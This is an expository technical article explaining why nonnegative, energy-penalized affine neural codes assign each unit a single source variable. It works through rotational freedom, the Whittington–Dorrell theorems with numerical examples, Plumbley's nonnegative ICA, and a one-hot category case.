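# Why nonnegative, energy-saving neural codes give each unit a single variable

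## Why linear codes can be rotated, and what nonnegativity changes

A neural code is the pattern of activity with which a group of biological or artificial neurons represents variables in the world, such as an animal's position or the orientation of an edge. Some neurons respond to only one variable. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of rodents fire according to where the animal is, and object-vector cells in the same region fire according to its distance and direction from objects. Other neurons, many of them in the prefrontal cortex, respond to several variables at once, and the units of trained artificial networks show the same variety. It is not obvious why any unit should respond to only one variable, because in linear codes, the simplest class, a population in which every unit responds to a blend of all the variables holds the same information, and can use the same energy, as one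 in which each unit responds to a single variable.

One explanation for why each unit encodes a single variable is that firing rates cannot fall below zero and activity uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that, under these two constraints, the code that uses the least energy for independent variables gives each unit a single variable. An example with two variables and two units is enough to show why.

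### Sources, units and costs

The sources, written s, are the variables that generate the data. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives the example of two microphones recording music and a voice in the same room. Sound adds linearly, so each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two, and the recordings are x = As, where the mixing matrix A holds the weights. A neural population may receive such a mixture or the sources themselves. We start with a population that receives the sources themselves, which is the simpler case.

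An affine code sets z = Ms + b, where s lists the sources and z lists the units' activities. The matrix M fixes how strongly each source drives each unit. The bias b is each unit's constant offset, which in a neuron would be its baseline firing rate. A linear readout W then recovers the sources as s = Wz + c, where the constant c cancels the bias.

A unit is aligned if its activity depends on at most one source, and mixed if it depends on two or more. In an affine code, a unit is aligned exactly when its row of the matrix M has at most one nonzero entry.

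The activity energy is the sum of the units' squared activities, averaged over the data. The weight penalty is λ times the sum of the squared entries of the readout matrix W. Without this penalty the problem has no solution, because dividing all activity by ten and multiplying the readout weights by ten gives the same readout with a hundredth of the energy, and this can be repeated forever. With the penalty, the sum of the two terms is smallest at the scaling that makes them equal. For a code with energy E and summed squared weights K before rescaling, that minimum is 2√(λEK). If two codes have the same K, the one with the lower E therefore has the lower minimum for every positive λ.

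As a running example, take two independent sources, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The simplest code copies them, with z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂. Each source has an average square of 1/3, so the activity energy is 2/3. The readout is the identity matrix, whose squared weights sum to 2.

### Rotational freedom

Now suppose the first unit carries 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ and the second carries 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂. Both units mix the sources, but a linear readout still recovers them: 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ equals s₁, and −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ equals s₂. Each unit's average squared activity is (0.64 + 0.36)/3, so the total is still 2/3. The squared readout weights again sum to 2.

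The numbers come out this way because the second code is a rotation of the first. Let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning one with QᵀQ = I, which rotates a space or reflects it without stretching it. Replace z by Qz and W by WQᵀ. Then:

- the reconstruction stays the same, since (WQᵀ)(Qz) = W(QᵀQ)z = Wz;
- the summed squared activity stays the same at every data point, since ‖Qz‖² = zᵀQᵀQz = ‖z‖²;
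- the summed squared weights stay the same, since tr(WQᵀQWᵀ) = tr(WWᵀ).

This is the rotational freedom of linear codes. A penalty on the incoming weights does not remove it, because rotation changes M to QM, which has the same sum of squares. More generally, as Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) explain in *Convex Efficient Coding*, the activity energy and the weight penalty for the best readout depend on the code only through the dot products between the population's responses to pairs of data points, and rotation preserves these dot products. The paper also points out that if codes could always be rotated without increasing these penalties, a single neuron's tuning would be arbitrary and a poor guide to what the population does.

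Trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer, have the same freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) showed that, with no penalty, the hidden code of a linear autoencoder can be transformed by any invertible matrix, including stretches and shears, without raising the loss. A squared penalty on the weights of both layers narrows the choice to orthogonal matrices, but no further. One can still recover the principal directions of the data, along which the data vary most, but only by decomposing the whole decoder matrix, because a single hidden unit need not represent any one of them.

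The code can still be rotated because the penalty treats all units alike. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that penalizing units unequally removes this freedom, so that the best solutions differ only by reflections. But the units then line up with the principal directions, which need not be the sources.

The same ambiguity arises in statistics when recovering sources from mixed recordings. Shlens splits the mixing matrix into a rotation, followed by a stretch and a second rotation, and shows that the covariance of the recordings determines the last two but not the first. Independent component analysis, the standard method for separating mixed signals, determines the first rotation by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, whereas the neural theory does so by penalizing energy use.

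### Why each constraint fails alone

When activity can be negative, an energy penalty on squared activity does not favor any one rotation of the code. In the calculation above, every rotation of the running picture has the same penalty, 2/3. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that the squared penalty is an exception, and that other penalties on activity or weights do break rotational symmetry.

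Without a penalty on activity, a nonnegative code can be rotated as freely as a signed one. In the running example, no rotated unit ever falls below −√2, so adding a bias of 1.5 to both units keeps them positive under any rotation. The readout's constant term cancels the bias, and the weight penalty does not include constant terms.

With both constraints in force, the bias has a price. The copied code needs a bias of 1 on each unit, because each source reaches −1. The first unit of the rotated code needs 1.4, because 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ reaches −1.4 when s₁ is at its lowest and s₂ at its highest. Biases add to the energy as squares, and (0.8 + 0.6)² = 1.96 is almost twice 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The same happens in the second unit. Here are several rotations side by side:

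| Rotation | Energy, signed activity | Bias needed per unit | Energy, nonnegative activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (copied code) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| 10° | 0.67 | 1.16 | 3.35 |
| 37° (the 0.8 and 0.6 code) | 0.67 | 1.40 | 4.59 |
| 45° | 0.67 | 1.41 | 4.67 |
| 90° | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

The squared readout weights sum to 2 in every row, so ranking the rows by energy or by total cost gives the same order. A quarter turn leaves the energy unchanged, since it only swaps the units and flips a sign, but a tilt of 10° raises it by a quarter. Near the aligned code, the extra energy grows in proportion to the angle, so there is no range of small tilts over which the energy stays nearly constant.

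When one unit's activity is plotted against the other's, the data fill a square. Activity energy is the average squared distance from the origin, where both units are silent. A square with its sides along the axes can have a corner at the origin, but a tilted square has to be further out to keep all activities nonnegative, so its energy is higher.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that this argument depends on the data containing a moment when both of the mixed unit's components are at their most negative. The unit needs the full sum of the two biases only because of that moment. If the two minima never coincide, a smaller bias is enough, and the mixed unit can use less energy than two aligned ones.

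### The claim and its limits

The central claim concerns affine codes that keep all activity at or above zero and let a linear readout recover the sources exactly. If the sources' extreme values occur together in every combination, the code with the lowest combined activity energy and weight penalty gives each unit at most one source. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved the claim in this form, and found that the relative strength of the two terms doesn't affect whether units align with single sources. The 2022 theorem for independent sources relies on an energy formula with one extra term, which vanishes only when every unit is aligned.

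The claim allows several units to encode the same source. Whittington and colleagues note that replacing a unit with four copies, each with half its activity and half its readout weights, reconstructs the data equally well and uses exactly the same energy. Some definitions of a "disentangled" code also require that each source appear in only one unit, but theirs does not.

The claim also doesn't fix the shape of a unit's response to its source. In the running example, a unit's activity can rise or fall with s₁ for the same energy. For a richer source, such as location in a room, the theory gives a reason for location to have its own population of cells, but not for grid cells to fire in a hexagonal pattern. The claim is only about which code uses the least energy, not whether an animal or a training algorithm finds it.

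### Where the constraints come from

The nonnegativity constraint holds because a neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes. An early version of the energy constraint appears in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961), which proposed that a sensory relay, where one set of nerve fibres passes signals to another, recodes its messages with little loss of information, using the code that needs the fewest impulses on average.

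Barlow's smallest example has two fibres entering the relay and two leaving it, each of which either fires or stays silent at a given instant. The four input patterns can be paired with the four output patterns in 24 ways, all of which preserve the information. The most economical codes assign silence to the most common input and a double impulse to the rarest, which leaves 2 of the 24. These two differ only by a swap of the output fibres, and they are equally good unless impulses in one fibre use more energy than in the other. Barlow was therefore already using this form of argument in 1961, in which many codes carry the same information and requiring economy leaves only one, up to a relabelling of the units.

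In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) judged that he had earlier overemphasized compression and economy in the number of neurons. That criticism does not apply to the present theory, which does not penalize the number of units. The theorem that Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved assumes more units than sources.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) estimated that in rodents, spikes use 47 per cent of the energy of excitatory signalling, and the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells use another 34 per cent. A later review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, reports that spikes use significantly less energy than such budgets predict, and that the budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle vesicles at the synapse. Although this shifts some of the energy use from spikes to synapses, synapses release transmitter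 when spikes arrive, so energy use should still grow with firing.

None of these figures shows that the square of the firing rate is the right cost. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington use it for mathematical convenience. It has precedents, including *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, where the metabolic cost is also a sum of squared rates. Whittington and Dorrell mention that baseline firing may protect cells against a build-up of ions, in which case it would not be pure waste.

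Machine learning has close counterparts to nonnegativity and the energy penalties. The ReLU, a common activation function, enforces nonnegativity by replacing negative values with zero. Some networks have a penalty on squared activity, and very many have weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical result: the only invertible linear maps that give the same result before or after a ReLU are those that reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors. Rotating the activity before the ReLU is therefore generally not equivalent to rotating it afterward. This makes the units' axes special, but the penalties are still needed to determine which variables end up on them. The result does not cover the gated layers of language models such as LLaMA and Qwen. A hidden unit in those layers multiplies two signals,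 and the product can be negative, so the argument from nonnegativity does not directly apply.

The evidence starts with proofs for affine codes, along with counterexamples that show where those proofs no longer apply. Experiments on trained networks let researchers remove one constraint at a time and check whether the units still align with single variables. Recordings from the entorhinal cortex show that cells encode space and reward separately in some tasks and mix them in others.

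## The proof for independent sources

Whittington and colleagues prove the result in two theorems, in a paper presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Theorem 1 holds the total variance of the units' activity fixed and shows that the codes with the least energy are aligned. Its proof takes a few lines of algebra and accounts for the whole effect of nonnegativity. But a code can meet all the conditions of Theorem 1 while leaving out most of the sources. Theorem 2 therefore drops the fixed variance and requires that a linear readout, with weights of limited size, recover the data exactly. In October 2026 Whittington and colleagues corrected Theorem 2, which is false without the added assumption that the code is affine.

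### Energy at fixed variance

Theorem 1 concerns k independent sources, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The code is affine, z = Ms + b, and no unit's activity may fall below zero. The variances of all the units must add up to a fixed number C. Without this last condition, the lowest-energy population would be silent, using no energy and representing nothing. The theorem is that, among all matrices M and biases b that meet these conditions, those with the least activity energy give each unit at most one source.

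The average square of any quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The sources have mean 0, so the mean activity of unit i is its bias bᵢ. The population's energy is therefore C plus the sum of the squared biases. Since C is fixed, codes can differ in energy only through their biases.

How small can a bias be? Write Mᵢⱼ for the weight of source j on unit i. A source with a positive weight pulls the unit's activity down furthest when it is at −a, and a source with a negative weight does so when it is at a. In both cases the pull is a|Mᵢⱼ|. Independent sources can all be at their worst values together, so the bias has to cover the full sum of these pulls:

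bᵢ = a Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|

Activity must always stay at or above zero, so the bias has to be large enough for the worst case, however rarely it occurs. A larger bias would add energy but no information, so the lowest-energy code uses exactly the bias that the worst case requires.

Squaring the bias produces two kinds of terms. Each weight multiplied by itself gives a² Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ², and each weight multiplied by a different one gives a² Σⱼ≠ₗ |Mᵢⱼ||Mᵢₗ|. The variances of independent sources add, so the total variance C equals σ² times the sum of all the squared weights. The terms of the first kind therefore come to (a²/σ²)C for every code, however it distributes its weights. Adding everything up gives the energy formula:

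energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ₗ |Mᵢⱼ||Mᵢₗ|

The first term is the same for all codes with variance C. The second is a sum of products of absolute values, so it is smallest when every product is zero, which happens exactly when every unit is aligned.

The absolute values remove the rotational freedom because rotation preserves sums of squares but not sums of absolute values. Among sets of weights with the same sum of squares, the sum of absolute values is smallest when only one weight is nonzero and largest when all are equal in magnitude. Because the absolute value has a corner at zero, the extra energy of a slightly tilted code grows in proportion to the angle rather than its square.

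In the running example, a is 1 and σ² is 1/3. Rotating the copied code by an angle θ gives one unit the weights cos θ and −sin θ and the other sin θ and cos θ. The variance C stays at 2/3. Each unit's cross terms come to 2|sin θ cos θ|, which equals |sin 2θ|, so the formula becomes

energy = 2/3 + 2(1 + |sin 2θ|)

The formula gives the same energies as the earlier table, from 2.67 for the aligned code to a maximum of 4.67 at 45 degrees. Variance accounts for only 0.67 of the energy. The remaining 2 in the aligned code comes from the nonnegativity constraint, and every other angle requires at least that much.

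The energy that mixing adds depends on the shape of the sources' distribution as well as on the angle. At 45 degrees, the worst rotation, the energy of the two-source code exceeds the aligned minimum by a fraction a²/(σ² + a²). Sources that take only the values −a and a have the largest possible variance for their range, σ² = a², so the increase is one half. For evenly spread sources, it is three quarters. If the sources are rarely far from zero, a² is much larger than σ², and the energy almost doubles.

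The extra energy that mixing requires also rises with the number of sources. Suppose that k evenly spread sources drive k units, and each unit weights every source by 1/√k or −1/√k, with the signs chosen so that the code is still a rotation or reflection of the aligned one. Every unit then needs a bias of √k.

| Sources and units | Bias per unit when evenly mixed | Energy, aligned | Energy, evenly mixed |
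|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 5.33 | 17.33 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 10.67 | 66.67 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 21.33 | 261.33 |

A code that mixes 16 sources evenly uses about twelve times as much energy as the aligned code, although the two would use the same amount if activity could be negative.

### A gap in Theorem 1

Fixing the total variance does not determine how much each source contributes. An aligned unit's energy is (1 + a²/σ²) times its variance, whichever source it encodes, so moving variance from one source to another leaves the total energy unchanged.

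In the running example, another code could have the first unit carry √2·s₁ + √2 and leave the second unit silent. Its variance is still 2/3, and its energy is 2/3 + 2, or about 2.67, the same as for the code that copies both sources. This code is aligned by the theorem's definition, but it carries no information about s₂. With a hundred sources, a code that dropped ninety-nine of them would also reach the minimum energy.

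Theorem 1 therefore proves that when the total variance is fixed, no code of least energy mixes sources. It does not show that such a code represents the sources, because a condition on the total variance is too weak to guarantee that. The natural remedy is to require that the rest of the brain or network can still decode the data from the population.

### Exact readout with limited weights

In Theorem 2, the sources have the same properties as before and generate the data through a mixing matrix, x = As (x = De in the paper). The columns of A are perpendicular to one another and all have length d. Whittington and colleagues call such columns scaled orthonormal. Every singular value of A equals d, which the paper writes as σ(D). The code is affine and nonnegative. A readout x = Wz + c reproduces the data exactly for every combination of the sources, and the squared entries of W sum to a fixed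 number K.

Under these assumptions the least possible activity energy is

(σ² + a²)k²d²/K

and only aligned codes reach it. Whittington and colleagues derive this value from the singular values of M. The calculation is easier to follow one source at a time, using a lemma that Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues proved on the way to their own theorem.

Column j of M, written uⱼ, lists the weights with which source j drives the units, and its length measures how strongly the population encodes that source. Exact readout means that W(Ms + b) + c = As for every possible s. The terms that vary with s must match, so WM = A, which means Wuⱼ = Aⱼ for each column j. Since no column of A is zero, no uⱼ can be zero, so every source must drive at least one unit, which rules out the code that drops s₂.

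Next comes the size of the readout. When source j changes, the data move in the direction of Aⱼ. Let rⱼ be the combination of readout weights that produces movement in that direction. Its dot product with uⱼ has to be d, so that a change in the source moves the data by the right amount. Its dot product with every other encoding uₗ has to be 0, so that the other sources do not interfere. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so rⱼ is at least d/‖uⱼ‖ long. The directions of the columns Aⱼ are perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the rⱼ add up to no more than K:

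K ≥ d² Σⱼ 1/‖uⱼ‖²

So a source that the population encodes weakly needs large readout weights. The two sides are equal only if each rⱼ points along its own uⱼ. Since rⱼ is perpendicular to all the other encodings, equality requires the encodings to be perpendicular to each other.

Suppose, for example, that the data are the two sources themselves and the encodings are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both encodings have length 1, as in the copied code, but they are not orthogonal. Recovering s₁ without interference from s₂ requires readout weights of 1 and −0.75, and recovering s₂ requires 0 and 1.25. The squared weights sum to 3.125, compared with 2 for the copied code. The energy is also higher, at 3.87 instead of 2.67, because the first unit now mixes the sources.

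To turn the limit on the weights into a limit on the activity, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any k positive numbers, their sum multiplied by the sum of their reciprocals is at least k², with equality only when all the numbers are the same. Applied to the squared lengths of the encodings, this gives

Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² ≥ k²d²/K

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of M. In the energy formula from Theorem 1, C is σ² times this sum, so the energy equals (σ² + a²) Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² plus the cross terms. The energy is therefore at least (σ² + a²)k²d²/K.

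We still need a code whose energy equals the lower limit. Let unit j carry α(sⱼ + a), with α² = kd²/K, and let any other units be silent. All activity is nonnegative. The readout weights from unit j are the entries of Aⱼ divided by α, so the squared weights sum to kd²/α² = K. Each active unit uses energy α²(σ² + a²), so the k active units use (σ² + a²)k²d²/K in total. This equals the lower limit, so the limit is the minimum. Any code with a mixed unit has positive cross terms in addition to an amount at least as large as this minimum, so it cannot be optimal.

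In the running example, d = 1, k = 2 and K = 2, so the minimum is (1/3 + 1) × 4/2, or about 2.67. The code with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has perpendicular encodings of equal length and the same K, so it differs from the optimum only by its cross terms, which add 1.92.

Under Theorem 2, codes that nearly drop a source also need more energy. For example, an aligned code might give s₂ only a twentieth of the total squared encoding length. Under Theorem 1, this would require no extra energy. With exact readout and K held at 2, however, the whole code has to grow until the weak encoding of s₂ is strong enough to read, which raises the code's energy to about 14. At the optimum, every source has the same encoding strength.

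### Why the theorem needs each assumption

Fixing K stops the code from shrinking, just as the weight penalty does. The published theorem required only that the squared readout weights have a finite sum, and under that condition the energy has no minimum. In the running example, the least energy for a given K is 16/3 divided by K, so raising K always lowers it. An upper limit on K would work as well as a fixed value, because the code with the least energy would always use all the weight the limit allowed.

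A penalty on the squared weights is more realistic than a fixed total, since neither a brain nor a trained network has a preset one. Whittington and colleagues show that the penalty leads to the same codes. If we minimize the activity energy plus λK, the formula for the least energy at each K gives a lowest total of 2kd√(λ(σ² + a²)), half from activity and half from weights. In the running example with λ = 1, that is 4.62, or 2.31 for each. Raising λ to 4 doubles the total and makes the best code more active, with smaller readout weights. The optimal units are aligned for every positive λ, because λ affects only how strongly they respond.

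Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. They fix the strength with which the population encodes each source and compare all the codes with those strengths. The readout weights are smallest when the encodings are perpendicular, as they always are in an aligned code because no two sources share a unit. For independent sources, the activity energy is also lowest when the code is aligned. Alignment therefore minimizes both the readout weights and the activity energy for any given strengths, whatever the value of λ. If the population receives the sources directly, a penalty on incoming weights doesn't change the comparison, because fixing the strengths fixes the sum of the squared incoming weights.

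The two costs agree only if the columns of A are perpendicular. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington explain that when the columns overlap, the weight penalty favors encodings that overlap too, which can make a mixed code optimal. The columns are often nearly perpendicular when there are many more data channels than sources. Whittington and colleagues prove that if the entries of A are random and independent with mean zero, its columns become perpendicular and equal in length as the number of channels grows. The typical cosine of the angle between two such columns is about 0.14 with 50 channels and about 0.014 with 5,000. But real sensory data may not resemble a random mixture, in which case having many channels doesn't guarantee that the columns are close to perpendicular.

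The source-by-source calculation still works if the columns are perpendicular but have different lengths d₁ to dₖ. The minimum energy becomes (σ² + a²)(d₁ + … + dₖ)²/K, and again only aligned codes reach it. At this minimum, sources with a larger effect on the data are encoded more strongly, with squared strength proportional to dⱼ. Whittington and colleagues propose the same solution for the version with a weight penalty but say their argument is not a full proof, and the calculation above supplies the missing step.

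The proof uses independence twice. First, independent sources reach every combination of their extremes, so the biases add in full. Second, their variances add without covariance terms. Sources that depend on one another may miss some combinations of extremes or have nonzero covariances, and in either case the energy formula changes.

The affine assumption is necessary only when there are more units than sources. When the numbers are equal and the readout is exact, the readout matrix has as many independent columns as there are units, so the data determine the activity of every unit, and that activity must be an affine function of the sources. With more units than sources, the readout cancels some patterns of activity, and a nonlinear code can use those patterns to stay nonnegative with less energy than a bias would require.

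### What the minimum leaves undetermined

The proof also shows why several units can share a source without using more energy, as in the earlier example of four half-strength copies. Only the length of uⱼ matters, and a source can spread that length over any number of units. The copies can differ in strength as long as the squares of their scaling factors sum to 1. For instance, two units with 0.6 and 0.8 times the original activity and readout weight can replace one.

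Splitting a unit in this way is a remnant of the rotational freedom of signed codes, because it amounts to rotating the activity of an active unit partly onto a silent one. This rotation keeps both activities nonnegative without additional bias, so it uses no extra energy. Rotating the activity of two units that encode different sources does require more bias, which is why nonnegativity separates the sources but leaves the units of a single source interchangeable. In the solution that Dorrell, Latham and Whittington describe, M can therefore have more nonzero entries than there are sources, but not fewer.

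Each unit is free to rise or fall with its source only when the source's range is symmetric. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues also allow asymmetric ranges. If a source varies between −1 and 3, a unit that rises with it needs a bias of only 1, but a unit that falls as the source rises needs 3, so the units that use the least energy all rise with the source.

The theorem does not determine which neuron encodes which source, since exchanging two units changes neither cost. Whittington and Dorrell argue that real neurons face different constraints, and that genetic cell types are a major reason. They expect these differences, which make some assignments use less energy than others, to encourage neurons with similar tuning to cluster.

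A recent theorem removes most of this remaining freedom. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify inputs, where the inputs are an invertible but possibly nonlinear function of the underlying sources. Within each class, the sources are independent and follow exponential distributions, which start at zero and have no upper limit. The paper first proves that any network with exactly as many units as sources and the lowest possible classification loss represents the sources linearly. It then adds conditions familiar from Theorem 1: nonnegative activity, a fixed population variance within each class, and the least activity energy. Under these conditions, every unit equals a positive multiple of one source, and every source has exactly one unit.

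The theorem requires exactly as many units as sources, so there are no spare units to encode a source twice. Each unit's activity must also rise with its source, because a unit whose activity fell would need an infinite bias to stay nonnegative. Unlike Theorem 2, this theorem allows a nonlinear mapping from sources to inputs. However, neither a brain nor a trained network is likely to have exactly as many units as sources.

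## Nonnegative independent component analysis

In *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* (2002), Plumbley showed that nonnegativity can remove the rotational freedom of a linear code without an energy penalty if the sources are never negative and sometimes come very close to zero. His proof relies on a fact about nonnegative matrices that also determines how the lowest-energy code represents categories. His method led to neural networks that learn to separate sources.

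### From an unknown mixture to an unknown rotation

Blind source separation is the task of recovering the sources s from the recordings x = As without knowing the mixing matrix A. The recordings alone do not determine the sources, because for any invertible matrix B, the mixing matrix AB and the sources B⁻¹s produce the same data. Independent component analysis (ICA) must therefore assume that the sources are independent.

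Most ICA methods begin by whitening the data with a matrix V that makes the signals h = Vx uncorrelated, each with variance 1. We can give every source variance 1 too, since any other scale can go into the mixing matrix A. The covariance of h is then (VA)(VA)ᵀ, and whitening makes this the identity, so VA is orthogonal. With ten sources and ten channels, this cuts the number of unknowns from 100 mixing weights to 45 rotation angles.

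Suppose one microphone records x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and another records x₂ = s₂. One way to whiten these recordings is to compute h₁ = 0.89x₁ − 0.45x₂ and h₂ = −0.45x₁ + 1.34x₂. Substituting the sources gives h₁ = 0.89s₁ + 0.45s₂ and h₂ = −0.45s₁ + 0.89s₂, which is a rotation of the sources by about 27 degrees. Whitening has removed the stretching and shearing, but h₁ and h₂ each still mix the two sources.

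Ordinary ICA finds the remaining rotation from the shape of the distributions, typically by searching for the rotation at which a measure of non-Gaussianity, such as kurtosis, reaches an extreme. This cannot work if all the sources are Gaussian, because independent Gaussian variables of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that, for non-Gaussian sources and an invertible mixing matrix, the data determine the sources up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. Because the shift is undetermined, ordinary ICA makes no use of where a source's zero lies.

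### Plumbley's theorem

Many sources cannot be negative, such as the concentration of an odour or the brightness of an image. Nonnegative ICA uses this fact but doesn't require the mixing weights to be nonnegative. A source can therefore subtract from a mixture, as a shadow subtracts from the light in an image.

The method first whitens the data without removing the mean. It computes the whitening matrix V from the covariance, which doesn't depend on the mean, and applies V to the original recordings. It then looks for a rotation that makes all the outputs nonnegative. If it subtracted the mean first, the position of zero would be lost, and every output would be negative some of the time at every rotation.

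The theorem shows that this recovers the sources if they are independent, nonnegative and well grounded. A source is well grounded if it has a positive probability of being below δ for every δ > 0. If y = Us, where U is orthogonal, then the outputs y are nonnegative with probability 1 if and only if U is a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of the sources.

One direction is immediate, since reordering nonnegative sources leaves them nonnegative. The other takes two steps.

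1. U has no negative entry. Suppose the weight of source j on output i is −w, with w > 0. Since source j is nonnegative and varies, it exceeds some positive level c with positive probability. Each of the other sources is below any chosen δ with positive probability, and because the sources are independent, all of this can happen at once. Source j then contributes less than −wc to the output. The others together add at most δ times the sum of their absolute weights, which is less than wc if δ is small enough. The output is therefore negative with positive probability.

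2. A nonnegative matrix with orthonormal columns has at most one nonzero entry in each row. The dot product of two different columns is zero, and it is a sum of products, one for each row. None of the products can be negative, so all of them are zero, and no row can have nonzero entries in both columns.

In a square matrix, each column must have at least one nonzero entry and each row can have at most one, so every row and column has exactly one. That entry is 1 because the columns have length 1, so U is a permutation. The second step also works for a matrix with more rows than columns. Several units can then share a source, but no unit can mix two.

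Take two sources spread evenly between 0 and 3.46, which gives them variance 1. If the search stops 10 degrees away from the right rotation, the outputs are

y₁ = 0.985s₁ − 0.174s₂ and y₂ = 0.174s₁ + 0.985s₂.

The second output is never negative. The first is negative whenever s₁ is less than 0.176 times s₂, and it can fall as low as −0.60. This happens in about 9 per cent of samples. Smaller errors are harder to detect, but much less so if the sources are often exactly zero:

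| Error in the rotation | Samples with a negative output, evenly spread sources | Samples with a negative output, sources that are zero half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.9% | 25.2% |
| 5° | 4.4% | 26.1% |
| 10° | 8.8% | 27.2% |
| 20° | 18.2% | 29.5% |

For the last column, each source is zero with probability one half and otherwise spread evenly above zero. The first source is therefore zero and the second positive in a quarter of the samples, and in those samples even the slightest tilt makes the first output negative.

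The theorem fails for sources that are not well grounded. If both sources in the example ranged from 0.75 to 4.21, they would have the same variance, but the output y₁ would never fall below zero, so the 10-degree error would pass the test no matter how many samples there were.

### Searching for the rotation

To find the rotation, *Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2003) turns the test into an error to minimize. The error is the squared difference between the whitened data and a reconstruction, which is made by setting every negative output to zero and rotating the result back. Because rotation preserves lengths, the error equals the sum of the squared negative outputs, so it is zero exactly when no output is negative.

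Plumbley's slides for a December 2002 workshop, *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis*, compare three ways to lower this cost. The first, nonnegative principal component analysis, is a learning rule that adjusts the weights in small steps and makes them orthogonal only gradually. The usual convergence proof does not cover it, because that proof requires a smooth function and the rule uses a rectifier. The second method rotates two outputs at a time. Each sample in which one output is positive and the other negative gives the pair a torque-like push proportional to their product, and the algorithm rotates the pair with the largest total torque. The third method rotates all the outputs together along the steepest path through the space of rotations. When separating mixed images, the learning rule ran for 200 passes through the data and the pairwise rotations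 ran for 22.

*Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* (Oja and Plumbley, 2004) later proved that a gradient search restricted to orthogonal matrices converges globally to the sources. The choice between pairwise and joint rotation depends largely on computing time. For n sources and p samples, *Non-negative Independent Component Analysis Algorithm Based on 2D Givens Rotations* (Ouedraogo, Souloumiac and Jutten, 2010) counts about 5n(n − 1)p operations for a sweep of its pairwise method, against 4n²p for a joint step. The pairwise method therefore needs fewer operations when there are fewer than five sources, and the same number when there are five.

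### Fixed zeros and free biases

An energy penalty would make no difference in Plumbley's problem, because multiplying the sources by an orthogonal matrix leaves their summed squared activity unchanged. Nonnegativity is enough on its own because, if a rotation makes an output negative, there is no adjustable bias to raise it back to zero or above.

In an affine code, the bias can shift each unit's activity, and the energy penalty brings the unit's lowest activity down to zero. Plumbley has to assume that the sources are well grounded, whereas in the energy theory the penalty grounds the units.

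The running example shows that the two arguments are close. With its bias, the copied code has two units that vary between 0 and 2, and its energy is 2.67. Rotating this activity, bias included, by 10 degrees leaves the energy at 2.67 but lowers the first unit's minimum to −0.35. In nonnegative ICA, this negative value is enough to reject the rotation. In an affine code, raising the first unit's bias by 0.35 makes the activity nonnegative again, but increases the energy to 3.35, the figure in the earlier table.

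For small errors, however, the extra energy grows in proportion to the angle, whereas Plumbley's cost, an average over samples, grows roughly with the cube of the angle when the sources are evenly spread. Doubling the error from 10 to 20 degrees makes Plumbley's cost about eight times larger. Close to the right rotation, few outputs are negative and those few are barely below zero, so the cost gives a search little guidance.

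Whitening also makes the encodings of the sources perpendicular and equally long, which is the readout's role in Theorem 2 of Whittington and colleagues. Whitening can do this for any mixing matrix with linearly independent columns, whereas the energy theorem requires columns that are already perpendicular. However, the energy theorem covers sources that take negative values, since a bias can shift them to be nonnegative, and it doesn't require knowing where their zero is.

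### One unit per category

The matrix fact in the second step of Plumbley's proof also applies to categories, such as which of several objects is in view. The theorem for independent sources does not cover categories, because exactly one is present at a time and so they are not independent.

Whittington and colleagues represent k equally common categories with a one-hot vector c, which has a 1 for the category that is present and 0s elsewhere. The data are x = Cc, where the columns of C are perpendicular and all have length d. A nonnegative code z must reproduce the data through a readout x = Wz without an offset, and the squared readout weights sum to K. The theorem is that in every code of least energy, each unit responds to at most one category.

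This theorem does not need to assume an affine code. With only k possible inputs, any code is a list of k responses, so we can write it as z = Mc, where column j of M is the population's response to category j. The activity is nonnegative exactly when every entry of M is.

Exact readout requires WM = C. The calculation from Theorem 2 then applies, with responses to categories in place of encodings of sources. The squared lengths of the k responses sum to at least k²d²/K, and they reach this value only if the responses are perpendicular and equally long. Each category occurs with probability 1/k, so the least possible energy is kd²/K. Since the responses are nonnegative, they can be perpendicular only if no two share an active unit.

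Suppose two categories have the responses (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier readout example, and let d = 1. The first unit is active for both categories, and the squared readout weights are again 3.125. To reduce them to K = 2, the activity has to grow until its energy is 1.56. With the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared readout weights are already 2 at an energy of 1.

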